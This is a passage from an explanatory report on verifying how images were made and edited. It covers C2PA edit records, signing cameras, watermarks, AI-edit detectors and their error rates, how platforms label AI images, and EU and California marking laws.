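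Gregory says that Apple also runs a private AI model that scores how well the raw data matches the physical characteristics expected of its sensors. If a series of photos from one sensor drifts too far from those characteristics, Apple can revoke them all. Gregory finds the secrecy defensible because publishing the model would help attackers. But the photographer could not test whether the model had made a mistake.

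Outsiders have examined parts of Apple's servers. Apple (2026) published an auditor's report on its controls over how it sets up Private Cloud Compute machines. The audit covers May 2025 to April 2026, before Reference Image came out. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a flaw in the same servers that earned its finder $150,000. The flaw was a path traversal, which lets a request reach files outside the folder meant for it. It shows that Apple's protected servers can contain serious mistakes, but the account concerns the servers' AI features and doesn't show that anyone could have forged a Reference Image.

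### Photographing a screen

A new iPhone, like other signing cameras, could validly sign a photo of a screen showing an AI-generated flood. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised this objection soon after Apple published the design.

Software can look for signs that a photo shows a screen, such as a pixel grid, reflections on the glass or a scene that lies entirely in one plane. Gregory notes that apps for verified photography have included such checks for some time, but that Apple's technical description doesn't specify whether its fraud model looks for screens. These checks estimate how likely it is that a photo shows a screen, so their results are less certain than verifying a signature.

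According to Digital Camera World's *Thank you, Sony! Camera Verify combats fake photos with 3D image authentication*, Sony's Camera Verify service includes depth data from the camera, which can indicate that the subject was a physical, three-dimensional scene. In a photograph of a real flooded street, the passer-by should be closer than the houses, while in a photograph of a screen showing that street, both would be at the same distance. Depth data is least helpful when the subject is flat, such as a document or a painted wall, or too far away for the camera to measure differences in distance.

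Even a perfect test for photographed screens would not detect staged scenes. Someone could flood a short stretch of road with a hose and take a genuine photograph of it. A record of capture and editing can't show that the flood was staged, so a checker would need other evidence, such as weather reports or pictures from other witnesses.

### Comparing the methods

| | Replay | Zero-knowledge proof | Protected execution |
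|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | About the same as the original edit | Minutes of computing for a large photo, but a quick check | Close to a normal run, on special hardware |
| Who sees the original | The checker | Only the editor | Only the editor, if the protection holds |
| Edits covered | Fixed operations exactly, generative ones roughly | Crops, resizing, blurs and colour changes | Any edit that the protected computer can run |
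| Whom the checker must trust, besides the original's signer | Whoever supplies the old software | The designers of the proof system and its code | The hardware's maker, the server's operator and the program's authors |

An editor can combine these methods. In the flooded street example, the image generator signs the first picture, and the user's program proves the brightening. The company that runs the fill model then signs the filled image on a protected server, and the user's program proves the crop and export starting from that signed image. A checker could follow the whole chain without seeing the passer-by, and only the generative fill would depend on special hardware.

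None of these methods tests the stated reason for an edit, because users with different motives could apply the same *f* to the same *x* and publish the same *y*.

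## Comparing the record with the pixels

Few editors will supply proof that their recorded edits produced the published picture, so most checkers will have only the record and the picture to compare. Without a record, a detector can address only whether anyone altered the image. The record lets checkers test more specifically whether the picture contains signs of AI where the record lists no AI use, and whether the altered areas match the recorded ones.

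Let *R* be the pixels inside the recorded regions and *D* the pixels that a detector marks as altered. Pixels in *D* but not in *R* may point to an unrecorded edit. Researchers usually measure how well two regions match by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover:

IoU = |*D* ∩ *R*| / |*D* ∪ *R*|

A perfect match scores 1, and regions that don't overlap score 0. In the flooded street, the recorded rectangle for the removed passer-by is 180 pixels wide and 460 high. If a detector marked a rectangle of the same size but 60 pixels too far to the right, the score would be 0.5:

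(120 × 460) / (240 × 460) = 0.5

This comparison adds little for the AI-generated street, because a detector should find signs of AI across the whole frame, which the generation entry already explains. It is more useful if the image began as a photograph. Suppose a signing camera captured a real flooded street, and someone then used AI to remove a passer-by. The record should mark the edited rectangle, but a dishonest editor might list only the brightening and the crop.

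### A watermark that contradicts the record

A watermark is often the strongest evidence in the pixels because an AI tool put it there on purpose, whereas a detector relies on accidental traces of AI use.

*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* tests what happens when a watermark and a signed record disagree. The researchers generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, an open image model, and turned off the model's own watermark. They then added Pixel Seal, a 256-bit watermark from Meta.

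They wrote two manifests for these images. The accurate one had a `created` action, the source type for AI-generated media and the model's name. The false one had an `edited` action by "PhotoEditor/2.0" and no source type. Both manifests had valid signatures, and the pixels were identical.

The researchers uploaded one of the images to the Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify site with each manifest in turn. The site labelled the image as AI-generated when it carried the accurate manifest, but showed a human edit and no sign of AI when it carried the false one. The only warning both times was that the site didn't recognise the certificate's issuer.

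The researchers' solution is a joint check. It reports a contradiction if a valid manifest doesn't disclose AI generation but the pixels contain an AI watermark. They tried it on seven groups of 500 images:

| Watermark | Manifest | Processing before signing | Lowest share of bits read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | None | 41% (average 50%) |
| Yes | None | None | 97% |
| Yes | Honest | None | 97% |
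| Yes | False | None | 97% |
| Yes | False | JPEG compression at quality 80 | 97% |
| Yes | False | 10% crop, then enlargement to the original size | 90% |
| Yes | False | Simulated screenshot | 91% |

The check classified all 3,500 images correctly, including the 2,000 with a contradiction. It counted a watermark as present if at least 75% of the bits were right, which is 192 of 256. If the decoder's output for an unmarked image is like a series of coin flips, it should get about 128 bits right, with a standard deviation of 8:

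√(256 × ½ × ½) = 8

The threshold is eight standard deviations above that average, so chance alone would almost never produce a false match.

#### Limits of the joint check

The perfect score depended on favourable conditions. The researchers signed the manifests with a certificate they had made themselves, so the Verify site showed a warning about the issuer that would have alerted a careful viewer. A certificate from a trusted issuer would remove that warning, but the forger would need to get a trusted product to sign the false list.

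The researchers also knew which watermark to look for and which 256 bits it should contain. Someone who comes across a picture of a flood online doesn't know which company's AI tool to suspect and may not have access to its decoder. If the tool added no watermark, there is none for the joint check to find. Turning off a watermark takes little effort when a model runs on the user's own computer, and the researchers did this with Stable Diffusion XL as their first step.

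All 500 base images were AI-generated, so the test doesn't show how the check would treat photographs with small AI edits. It could easily misjudge them. The check looks for the source type `trainedAlgorithmicMedia`, but an accurate record of the passer-by's removal would use `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia`. If the fill tool also added a watermark, a program that accepted only the first value would wrongly report a contradiction. The same could happen if the program read only the latest manifest and the AI disclosure was in an earlier one. A practical version would have to accept both source types and search the whole manifest history.

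#### Is the false manifest valid?

The false manifest printed in the paper seems to break C2PA's rule that the first action must be `created` or `opened`. The printed version may be an excerpt. If it is complete, a strict checking tool should have rejected it, but the Verify site apparently didn't.

The rule also affects how much a forger can hide by omission. The researchers say that an honest record and a misleading one differ by only one field, which the specification lets signers omit. This isn't true of a list that starts with `created`, where C2PA requires a source type, so the forger would have to enter a false one.

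An edit record that starts with `opened` can be accurate and still mislead. If the picture of the flooded street had already lost the image generator's manifest, an editing program would sign an accurate record that doesn't mention AI. The watermark would then contradict the impression that AI wasn't involved.

The researchers suggest that C2PA could require software to look for existing watermarks before it signs. An editing program could then record that the picture it opened contained an AI watermark. This would help most with accidental losses, but each program would need access to other companies' watermark decoders.

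#### The order of the checks

A tool that can read both the edit record and the watermark can miss conflicts between them if it checks one only when the other is missing. *Origin Lens* (Loth, Conceicao Rosario and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone app that examines C2PA data, ordinary metadata and watermarks. The app looks for a watermark automatically only if it finds no C2PA manifest. It shows a valid manifest from a trusted signer in green, or in purple if the manifest discloses AI.

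Checking the manifest before the watermark protects privacy, because the app has to send the picture to an outside service to look for a watermark. But a picture with a valid but misleading manifest would apparently get a green result and never reach the watermark check, so a forger would do better to attach a false record than none. An app could avoid this by offering the watermark check for every picture and asking for permission before uploading it.

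### Detecting edits that leave no watermark

Without a readable watermark, a checker has to rely on a detector. Older detectors look for local traces, such as a seam around a pasted object or an area with a different compression history. Many current AI editors leave few of these traces because they redraw the whole picture, even when the user asks for a single change such as "remove the sign".

In November 2026, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues tested detectors on such edits in *Seeing the Edit*. The main test used 1,950 photographs edited by Google's Nano-Banana model and 1,950 authentic ones. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random edited image a higher score than a random authentic one. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing.

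None of the detectors that the researchers tested as released scored above 58%. Training on Nano-Banana's edits raised the scores of three older detectors, TruFor, PIM and MVSS-Net, to between 98.7% and 100%. The researchers' own model, a small vision-language model trained to give a verdict and draw boxes around the edits, reached 93.1%.

#### Compression, resizing and cropping

Nguyen and colleagues then processed the test images in ways that resemble what websites do. The table gives the AUC of the four trained detectors:

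| Processing | New model | TruFor | PIM | MVSS-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1% | 99.1% | 98.7% | 100% |
| JPEG at quality 75 | 88.0% | 98.0% | 97.9% | 100% |
| JPEG at quality 50 | 80.3% | 95.9% | 92.0% | 100% |
| Each side reduced to 75% | 86.4% | 94.9% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Each side reduced to 50% | 75.5% | 72.6% | 82.6% | 100% |
| Crop to 80% of each side | 84.3% | 98.1% | 94.1% | 100% |

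Halving the image size reduced performance the most for every detector except MVSS-Net. The practical effect is larger than the AUC shows. At its normal threshold, the new model caught 60.1% of the edits in the unprocessed images but only 9.9% in the half-size ones. If a reader has only a small web copy of the flooded street picture, the detector might therefore miss an edit that it would have flagged at full size.

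Photographing a screen can disrupt detectors even more. Jia and colleagues compare detectors on a dataset that includes "re-digitised" images, which are digital images that someone has captured again. One detector, DIRE, had an overall accuracy of 79.4% but recognised only 1.4% of the re-digitised fakes. DRCT, the best detector in that comparison, fell from 89.6% to 64.3%. A detector may fail to expose a signed photograph of a screen because re-capture both produces the misleading camera record and weakens the evidence against it.

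#### What the detectors recognise

MVSS-Net's perfect scores don't mean that it can detect every AI edit. When Nguyen and colleagues gave 390 of the same photographs and instructions to a different editor, Qwen-Image-Edit, MVSS-Net's AUC fell from 100% to 69.0% and TruFor's from 94.1% to 41.2%. On edits by 18 further AI editors, the trained detectors and the new model scored between 44.8% and 59.6% overall.

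An experiment with two kinds of mixed image helps explain this. In the first, the researchers pasted the original pixels back over the edited area of Nano-Banana's output, which removed the visible edit. In the second, they pasted only the edited area onto the untouched photograph. TruFor detected the first kind more easily, with an AUC of 82.4% against 71.9% for the second, and MVSS-Net and the new model showed the same pattern. The detectors had mainly learned to recognise a faint trace that Nano-Banana leaves across the whole picture, rather than the edit itself.

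The researchers couldn't determine whether the trace comes from the way Nano-Banana redraws images, from Google's SynthID watermark, which its outputs carry, or from both. Adding examples from seven other editors to the training data raised the AUC by less than five percentage points on eleven editors absent from that data. On edits by DALL-E 2, an older OpenAI model that was also absent, the AUC rose by about 11 points but reached only 55.5%.

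An edit record may list the AI tool, so a checker could choose a detector trained on that tool's output. Such a detector should be good at confirming that the tool processed the picture. Finding a hidden edit is harder because the record doesn't list the tool used for that edit.

#### Matching the edited area

When an AI editor leaves traces across the whole picture, it is also difficult to compare the region in the edit record with the region a detector marks. A user might ask the editor to remove only a passer-by, and the software might correctly record the rectangle where the figure stood. If the editor redrew the whole frame, a detector could mark pixels everywhere. A checker who treated every mark outside the rectangle as an unrecorded edit would wrongly accuse the user.

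Fill tools that paste the original pixels back around the repainted area should leave less evidence outside the rectangle. Their output resembles the test images that contained only the edited patch, which were harder for the detectors to recognise.

The detectors' maps are also imprecise. The average IoU with the true edited area was 0.16 for the new model and between 0.29 and 0.35 for the three older detectors after training. The new model drew a box around the entire image for 65% of the edits it recognised. In the cropped flooded street, such a box would have an IoU of 0.06 with the recorded rectangle, even if the record were accurate.

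Removing an object was the hardest of the 13 kinds of edit to detect. The new model caught 38.7% of removals, compared with 70.0% of added objects, and its IoU for removals was about 0.06. Readers therefore most need the record for edits like the passer-by's removal, where a detector helps least. A checker with the signed original could compare the two pictures instead.

#### Written evidence and intent

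Nguyen and colleagues also trained versions of their model to explain their verdicts with short claims about visible evidence, each linked to a box in the picture, and a plausible purpose for the edit. These explanations would be easy to compare with an edit record, because both describe an operation, a region and a reason.

Having the model explain its verdicts lowered its AUC, which fell to 53.1% when it wrote the evidence before the verdict. Putting the verdict first and giving it more weight in training raised the AUC to 87.2%, still below the 92.7% of a version that gave the purpose but no written evidence.

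The explanation did influence the verdict. In one test of the version that reasoned first, the researchers painted over the region the model had cited. This changed the verdict to "authentic" for 76.6% of the edits, compared with 36.9% when they painted over a random region of the same shape. But the same thing happened with false alarms, where there was no edit to find. In another test, they gave the model reasoning it had written about a different picture, and its verdict matched that reasoning every time. A fluent account of odd shadows near the kerb is therefore not separate evidence for the verdict, because if the account is wrong, the verdict will probably be wrong too.

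The model's predictions of intent are even less reliable. On familiar kinds of edit, its main prediction matched the reference label 64.2% of the time, while always answering "benign aesthetic" would have matched 58.6%. On new kinds of edit, it matched 51.2%, well below the 79.2% for always answering "benign aesthetic". Two AI models produced the reference labels without seeing the users' instructions.

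The labels describe what someone could plausibly use the edit for, not the editor's motive. In one example, an AI editor removed a speedboat and its wake from a photograph of a lake. The edit is labelled "misinformation", with a severity of 2 out of 3, although a person could remove a boat to get a calmer view. If an edit with such a label had the stated reason "remove distracting passer-by", the mismatch would justify checking what the edit hid, but it wouldn't show that the editor had lied.

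### Reconstructing a missing history

Detectors usually score an image in its current state. Other methods are designed to recover the steps that produced the image, which would let a checker compare the edit record with those steps instead of with a score.

In *Image Provenance Analysis at Scale* (2018), Moreira, Bharati and colleagues search a large collection for images that share content with the disputed one. Their software matches details between each pair of images, estimates which are most similar and links them in a graph, with arrows from likely sources to likely copies. For the photograph of the flooded street, such a graph might connect the published version to an earlier post in which the passer-by is still visible. The arrow could point the wrong way, but finding the earlier picture would still be valuable. The method can't help if nobody published the earlier version.

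In *Detecting and Recovering Sequential DeepFake Manipulation* (2022), Shao, Wu and Liu trained a model to list the changes made to a face in order, such as a new nose followed by different eyes, from the altered image alone. They later added distortions such as compression to make the task more realistic, but the model can only identify a short list of facial edits seen in training. A street scene can contain almost any edit, and different sequences can produce the same pixels, so this work doesn't offer a general way to recover an edit record.

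#### Watermarks that change with the picture

A watermark can make the problem easier if a camera or image generator adds it before the editing starts. Most watermarks should survive edits unchanged. Chang and Echizen (2025), in *Tell-Tale Watermarks for Explanatory Reasoning in Synthetic Media Forensics*, designed one that changes along with the picture. It contains three hidden patterns:

- a blank canvas, which shows where someone has replaced content
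- a colour wheel, which shifts when someone adjusts the colours
- a pattern of waves, which bends when someone rotates, moves, scales or slants the picture

A decoder extracts the altered patterns. The software then applies possible edits to clean copies of the patterns and looks for the sequence *f* that best reproduces what it extracted:

*f* = argmin ‖*f*(*w*) − *ŵ*‖

Here *w* is the original pattern and *ŵ* is the extracted one. The software doesn't need the original picture because it already has the original pattern.

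The method recovered rotation, movement, scaling and slant very accurately. Its maps of replaced content had an average IoU between 0.6 and 0.7. This is much better than the results in *Seeing the Edit*, although the two studies used different images and edits.

Brightness and contrast were harder to estimate. The edits ranged from 0.75 to 1.25, where 1 meant no change. When the researchers replaced some content and then changed the brightness, the brightness estimate was off by about 0.09 on average, so a 15% brightening could easily look like 6% or 24%. The contrast estimate for the same images was off by about 0.05, even though nobody had changed the contrast. A checker would have to ignore small differences between the record and the watermark.

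The tests used images of only 128 × 128 pixels and didn't include cropping. The method also assumes that content edits come first, colour changes second and geometric changes last. In the fuller record of the flooded street, the user brightened the picture before using generative fill, which would break this assumption.

If the method worked on full-size pictures, it would give someone checking an image evidence that didn't come from the editing program. The watermark could reveal that content in the rectangle had been replaced, even if the record listed only a brightness increase. A trustworthy source would still have to add the watermark, and an attacker could try to erase it.

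#### Recovering the input

Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrosynthesis of Synthetic Media for Explainable AI Provenance Forensics*, try to recover the picture that a user gave to an AI model. Their software makes slight changes to the input before the model processes it. A decoder can later reconstruct that input from the output. To check the result, the software runs the reconstructed input through the same model again and measures how closely the new output matches the disputed picture:

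‖*G*(*E*(*D*(*y*))) − *y*‖ ≤ *T*

In this formula, *y* is the disputed picture, *D* is the decoder, *E* is the software that prepares the input, *G* is the model, and *T* is the largest difference the checker accepts. A close match suggests that this model made the picture.

The experiments used Pix2Pix and CycleGAN, two image-conversion models much older than today's commercial editors. A decoder for modern fill tools could be very useful, because it might recover the missing passer-by. It might also recover a child's face that a newspaper had hidden, so the company running the decoder would need to control who could use it.

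### How often an alarm is right

A detector's error rates don't by themselves show how much to trust an alarm. That also depends on how common hidden edits are. If *p* is the share of images with a hidden edit, *s* the share of those edits that the detector catches and *a* the share of other images that it wrongly flags, then the share of alarms that are right is:

*ps* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)*a*]

As an illustration, suppose 1% of signed images hide an AI edit. A detector catches 80% of them and gives false alarms for 5% of the rest. These figures are invented. In a batch of 10,000 images, the result would be:

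| | Images | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden AI edit | 100 | 80 |
| No hidden AI edit | 9,900 | 495 |
| Total | 10,000 | 575 |

Only 80 of the 575 alarms, or about 14%, would be right, so a news website that labelled every flagged picture "secretly edited" would mislabel most of them.

The rates measured in *Seeing the Edit* give a similar figure. On the one editor it had trained on, the new model caught 60.1% of edits and wrongly flagged 3.9% of unedited images. If 1% of images were edited, about 13% of its alarms would be right. Jia and colleagues give a more favourable example, in which a detector catches 90% of edits with a 1% false alarm rate, and about 48% of its alarms are right.

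Other evidence can make the same alarm much more convincing. Suppose a checker already thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden edit, perhaps because a witness remembers someone standing in the street. With the first detector, an alarm would raise this to 80%:

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.8

A second detector could also help, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. In the 1% example, if two fully independent detectors with the same error rates both flagged an image, they would be right about 72% of the time. Real detectors are often trained on the same data and make the same mistakes. Jia and colleagues recommend treating such detectors as a group rather than as separate sources of evidence.

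### What agreement, contradiction and silence justify

An image's pixels can agree with its edit record, contradict it, or be inconclusive. How much a checker should conclude from the result depends on the kind of evidence behind it.

If the record and a watermark both identify a picture as AI-generated, that is strong evidence that it is. A stranger who found both in the picture of the flooded street could confidently reject the caption "our street this morning". The two signals may not be independent, because the same company often writes the record and adds the watermark, but an AI company has little reason to fake both.

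If a detector marks the same region as an entry in the edit record, the match supports only that entry. For example, if the detector marks the rectangle where the passer-by stood, the checker has some reason to believe that AI changed that area. But the editor could have disclosed that edit and hidden another, such as a raised waterline.

A contradiction between the record and the pixels justifies an investigation, but its strength as evidence depends on what revealed it. A reliable watermark match is good evidence that an AI tool processed the picture, even if the record lists no AI. The manifest may have been lost, the record may be false, or someone may have copied the watermark from another image. The watermark also might not show how much the AI changed, so a genuine flood photograph could contain one after a tiny edit. A detector's alarm is weaker evidence and should normally lead only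 to a closer look, a request for the original or a search for earlier copies. Jia and colleagues argue that a public accusation needs much stronger support than a decision to review a picture, because a mistaken accusation does more harm.

Someone could also attach a record of AI generation to a genuine flood photograph to discredit it. If the AI company named in the record watermarks all its output, a missing watermark would be a good reason to doubt the record, provided the file's hash matches the manifest. A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the file since it was signed, so any watermark should still be readable. A missing watermark would be much weaker evidence in a resized copy whose hash no longer matches.

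When neither the record nor the pixels show any sign of AI, the checker has learned little. In the illustration, a clean result from the detector would lower the chance of a hidden edit from 1% to about 0.2%. With the new model's detection rate for removed objects, and the same 3.9% false alarms, it would fall only to about 0.6%:

(0.01 × 0.613) / (0.01 × 0.613 + 0.99 × 0.961) ≈ 0.006

An accurate label for that result would be "no AI edit found". The check could not support a label such as "no AI used" or "authentic", especially for a small copy of a picture from which someone might have removed a person.

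## What viewers are shown and what the law requires

Few people who come across the flooded street online will run a detector or open a manifest. Most will rely on what the website displays, which may be an icon, a short label or nothing at all. C2PA's guidance for designers describes four levels of display:

| Level | What viewers get | For the flooded street |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An icon showing that a record exists and whether it passed the checks | A small "CR" symbol |
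| 2 | A summary | "Made with AI", the signer and the date |
| 3 | The detailed history | The generation, the edits and thumbnails of earlier versions |
| 4 | A separate forensic tool | Every field, signature and certificate |

Checking sites generally offer the third level, while social networks tend to stop at the first or second. Young and colleagues compared five networks using an AI image with Content Credentials. LinkedIn displayed the icon automatically, and clicking it opened the provenance details. In the examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, a label appeared after the uploader chose to declare AI use, which someone passing off the flooded street as news would have no reason to do.

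Networks also label some images automatically, but they miss many. LeeYouk (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, notes that in the September 2026 test by Rijsbosch and colleagues, only 61% of the uploads with standard AI signals received a label. The researchers also found that only 33% of the deepfakes experts had identified in high-risk subject areas had a label from the platform.

Meta tells viewers whether a label came from a technical signal or from the uploader. This helps them judge the label, because a technical signal is evidence of AI use even if the uploader denies it, while a declaration depends on the uploader's honesty.

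Phone apps can show more. Google Photos has a panel called "How this was made", and Apple's Photos app places a Reference Image next to the edited photo. But these displays help only people who view the picture in those apps with its data intact.

### Whether people use the details

Few figures seem to exist on how many people click on a Content Credentials icon. *Signals of Provenance* (2025) reports interviews with 28 people, 13 of them blind or with low vision, about AI labels on social media. Both groups often overlooked the platforms' labels and relied more on titles and comments. Interviews can't show how common this is, but they suggest that many viewers won't reach a list of edits.

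The most direct test of whether such details improve judgement is a 2023 study in which Feng and colleagues showed provenance information to 595 people in the US and Britain. The information often led them to doubt deceptive pictures, particularly when it revealed that someone had combined several images. But when it was incomplete or invalid, some participants also disbelieved honest pictures. Viewers could likewise disbelieve a genuine flood photograph if a website resized it and the old hash no longer matched.

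According to Adobe Research (2026), a more recent study by University of Bergen researchers found that showing C2PA information beside news images significantly increased the images' perceived credibility and trust in the news source. Adobe helped found C2PA, so it has an interest in this result. More trust is an improvement only if the image is authentic, and the same display could presumably raise trust in a forgery, such as the ones that Nikon's camera signed.

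Labelling AI images can also affect how people judge unlabelled pictures. Höltervennhoff and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 1,300 people in the US and the EU for *That's another doom I haven't thought about*. As intended, labels made people less likely to believe false claims shown with AI images. But they also made people more sceptical of true claims shown with labelled AI images, and more willing to believe false claims shown with human-made images. People would therefore be more likely to believe that an old flood photograph was taken this morning if the pictures around it had AI labels.

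Camera credentials could have the opposite side effect. Young and colleagues expect that as credentials become common, people may grow suspicious of pictures that lack them. People would then be less likely to trust a picture from a witness whose phone is too old to add credentials. A website that displays both AI labels and camera credentials would need to explain that a picture with neither could be authentic, edited or AI-generated.

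#### A feed with full histories

LeeYouk built a test social media feed in which each post could include the source images, the prompts, the purpose of the AI use and the edited regions. Fifteen viewers looked at nine posts about a US-Iran conflict. Three posts had AI-generated images, three had AI-edited photographs, and three had unaltered images.

Afterwards, 14 of the 15 viewers said the information helped them decide how much to trust an image. One viewer, shown a post with an altered photograph of graves, hadn't known that AI could change details of a real photograph. Another trusted the post less because the edit seemed unnecessary.

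On a five-point scale, viewers gave the AI-generated picture an average credibility of 1.53, the AI-edited picture 2.33 and the picture made without AI 4.27. The pictures had different subjects, so AI use may not explain the whole difference. In 26 of 135 ratings, viewers were comfortable with the disclosure but had little trust in the picture, which is reasonable when, for example, an accurate record shows that AI generated a picture of an airstrike that never happened.

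The LeeYouk study didn't compare a full history with a plain label, so it doesn't show that the full history works better. It also can't show how often people would open the details unprompted, because the viewers had a checklist with instructions to do so.

#### Records that people fill in themselves

Fifteen other participants took the role of a magazine editor and wrote disclosures for three images. They had no reason to deceive anyone and had notes describing how AI had been used, but they still made many mistakes.

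For a fully generated picture of an airstrike, nine of the 15 participants chose the category "scene simulation", but two chose "visual enhancement" and one chose "audio cleanup". Six marked nearly the whole picture as AI-generated, three marked only part of it, and six marked nothing. Nine attached source pictures for another image, although it came without an original. Three attached links to AI chats, all about other images. For a different picture, one participant wrote "removed excavators" but left out a colour change that the prompt had also requested.

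Editing software could have recorded most of these facts automatically, so it makes sense to have people type only what it can't record, such as their reasons.

But a display should show what an edit did before giving the reason for it. The creators could choose what text to display over the altered region, and in 33 of 45 disclosures they chose only the purpose. Viewers would then see "remove distracting passer-by" before they saw what the edit did. Reasons can be persuasive. LeeYouk cites a study by Li and Lu in which people responded more favourably to AI-generated news images when the stated purpose was to protect someone's privacy than when it was to save money. A false reason could have the same effect.

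### A real photograph with an AI label

A binary AI label allows an attack that needs no forgery. Young and colleagues describe someone who uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a genuine photograph. The tool accurately records that AI modified the picture. The attacker then circulates this version and points to the label as evidence that the event in the photograph never happened.

The attack works because a single AI step is enough to trigger the label. Let *a*ᵢ be true if step *i* used AI. The label *L* is then:

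*L* = *a*₁ or *a*₂ or … or *a*ₜ

Suppose a photograph of a real flood measures 1,536 by 1,024 pixels, and someone uses AI to remove a raindrop that covers a square of 20 by 20 pixels. The edit affects about 0.025% of the frame:

(20 × 20) / (1,536 × 1,024) ≈ 0.00025

The photograph could now get the same label as the AI-generated street. This can also happen by accident, since some photo apps apply AI touch-ups without the user realising.

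Young and colleagues propose that verification sites mark the edited region and, where possible, show a thumbnail of the original, so that a viewer could see, for example, that only a raindrop had been removed. They also want social networks to let users download the full manifest or open it in another tool, because a busy feed has little room for it.

This would be a large improvement over a label that only says "AI", and it would also expose a major edit that someone had described as a touch-up. A simpler rule based on the size of the edit wouldn't work, because an edit of 20 by 20 pixels could change either a raindrop or a number on a depth gauge, and changing the number would matter much more.

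The attacker still has some control over what viewers see. C2PA doesn't require the region field, so the attacker could choose a tool that omits it. They could also choose an AI editor that redraws the whole picture, and an accurate region would then cover the entire frame. The thumbnail would be more useful in that case, because viewers could see that the two versions looked almost the same. But a later signer can redact a thumbnail, and a social network might remove the manifest and base its label on a surviving watermark.

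A thumbnail also doesn't prove that the earlier version came from a camera. If the photograph had no record before the edit, the attacker could say that AI had generated the earlier version too. The photographer would need other evidence, such as a camera's signed manifest or the original file.

### How much detail to show

A detailed history helps most when viewers have a specific question that a label can't answer, such as how deep the water was in a photograph edited to remove a passer-by. Settings such as the random seed would help only an expert repeating the edit. Technical information can also impress people who don't understand it. LeeYouk's feed included an automatic detector and named the datasets behind it. One viewer wrote that they didn't know how these worked, but the result did "appear very confident".

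More detail can also reduce trust in the publisher. LeeYouk cites research in which detailed disclosures about AI use in news led readers to check sources more often but made them less trusting and less willing to subscribe. The extra checking is good for readers, but a publisher might see only the lost subscriptions. Schilke and Reimann found in 13 experiments that disclosing AI use reduced trust in the person who disclosed it, whether the disclosure was voluntary or required.

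Creators seem to expect this penalty. One person in LeeYouk's preliminary interviews used generative fill to adapt magazine images to a layout without disclosing it. They considered the edits minor and feared that readers would see an AI label, assume the whole post was generated and scroll past. A label such as "AI extended the background" would reduce that risk more than "AI info" does.

The most useful display for an ordinary viewer would probably be a sentence and two pictures. For the edited photograph, the sentence could be "AI replaced a person on the right side of this photo", above the versions before and after the edit. A link could lead to the complete list, with any AI edits at the top so that 30 colour adjustments didn't hide one removal. The software would still have to choose which edits come first, and it can't predict which question a reader will ask.

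### What a detailed log gives away

The details in an edit record that help someone check an image can also expose the person who made it, even if no entry contains a name or address. Suppose a photographer uses AI to hide a face in a picture of a protest and records the reason as "protect my colleague from the night shift". The reason links the photographer to a workplace, the time shows when they were editing, and the edited region shows which face the authorities could look for in other pictures. The stated reason is especially risky here because it can reveal what the editor wanted to hide.

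Some creators also regard prompts as part of their craft. In LeeYouk's main study, 13 of the 15 creators were comfortable sharing prompts and chat logs, but seven worried that others would reuse their prompts. All 15 worked with images and notes the researchers supplied, so they had less to lose than with their own work.

Adobe's *Generative AI content transparency* describes a change in August 2026 that automatically attaches C2PA data to AI-generated and AI-edited content, with no way for users to turn it off. The data may include the time and a unique identifier for each use of generative AI. An outsider can't tell from the identifier who used the tool, but if a company's logs link it to an account, a court or government could demand the user's name.

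Software could keep most of the benefit by publishing only the tool, operation, region and type of source, and keeping prompts and reasons private. To let the user prove later what they had typed, it could put a hash in the public record:

*c* = *h*(*r*, *p*)

Here *p* is the prompt and *r* is a secret random value that prevents outsiders from guessing short prompts. In a dispute, the user could reveal both, and anyone could check them against *c*. A protester could choose never to reveal them. The region and thumbnail would still need separate protection.

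### What the law requires

Laws in the EU, California and China now require some AI tools to mark their images, but none requires a step-by-step edit history.

| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI tools must attach | A machine-readable mark | Hidden data about the tool and its use | A visible label and a tag in the file |
| Edit history | Not required | Not required, but platforms must let users inspect certain provenance data from 2027 | Not required |
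| Must platforms keep the record? | Not under the AI Act | Yes, from 2027, where technically feasible | They must check the tag and add their own details, and nobody may maliciously remove it |

#### The European Union

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU AI Act apply from 2 August 2026 (Daws, 2026, *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force*). Providers of generative AI must mark their output in a machine-readable format so that software can detect it as AI-generated. A later regulation gave tools already on the market another four months (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*), until 2 December. According to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

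The marking duty doesn't apply to AI that assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter the material. Removing a raindrop might therefore need no mark, which would weaken the trivial-edit attack. Removing the passer-by would be less likely to qualify for this exception.

Ball objects that a company can fully comply even if a person who receives the image in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. A separate duty requires visible disclosure of deepfakes, with lighter rules for evidently artistic or satirical work. This duty applies to people and organisations that use AI professionally, so it would usually not cover someone who posted the flooded-street image from a personal account.

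The EU's code of practice gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Under its first draft, from December 2025, companies would combine signed metadata with an invisible watermark. In the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, the chairs of the group responsible for the marking rules say the published code is aligned with California's act. This should make it easier for a company to use one system in both places.

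#### California

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026. Senate Bill 1000, which amended it, became law on 30 September and applied immediately (bill text in CalMatters, 2026). The act now covers anyone who makes a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in the state. Previously, it applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users (Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*, 2026).

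The tool must embed hidden data listing the company's name, the system's name and version, the time, a unique identifier and whether AI created or altered the content. It may instead embed a link to a permanent web page with this information. Companies must also provide a free checking tool, but they no longer have to offer users a visible label.

Adobe's new data has almost the same contents, so the law may make real records more like the minimal example of the flooded street. A compliant record would show that AI altered a photograph, but it wouldn't have to include the altered region, the missing passer-by or the reason for the change.

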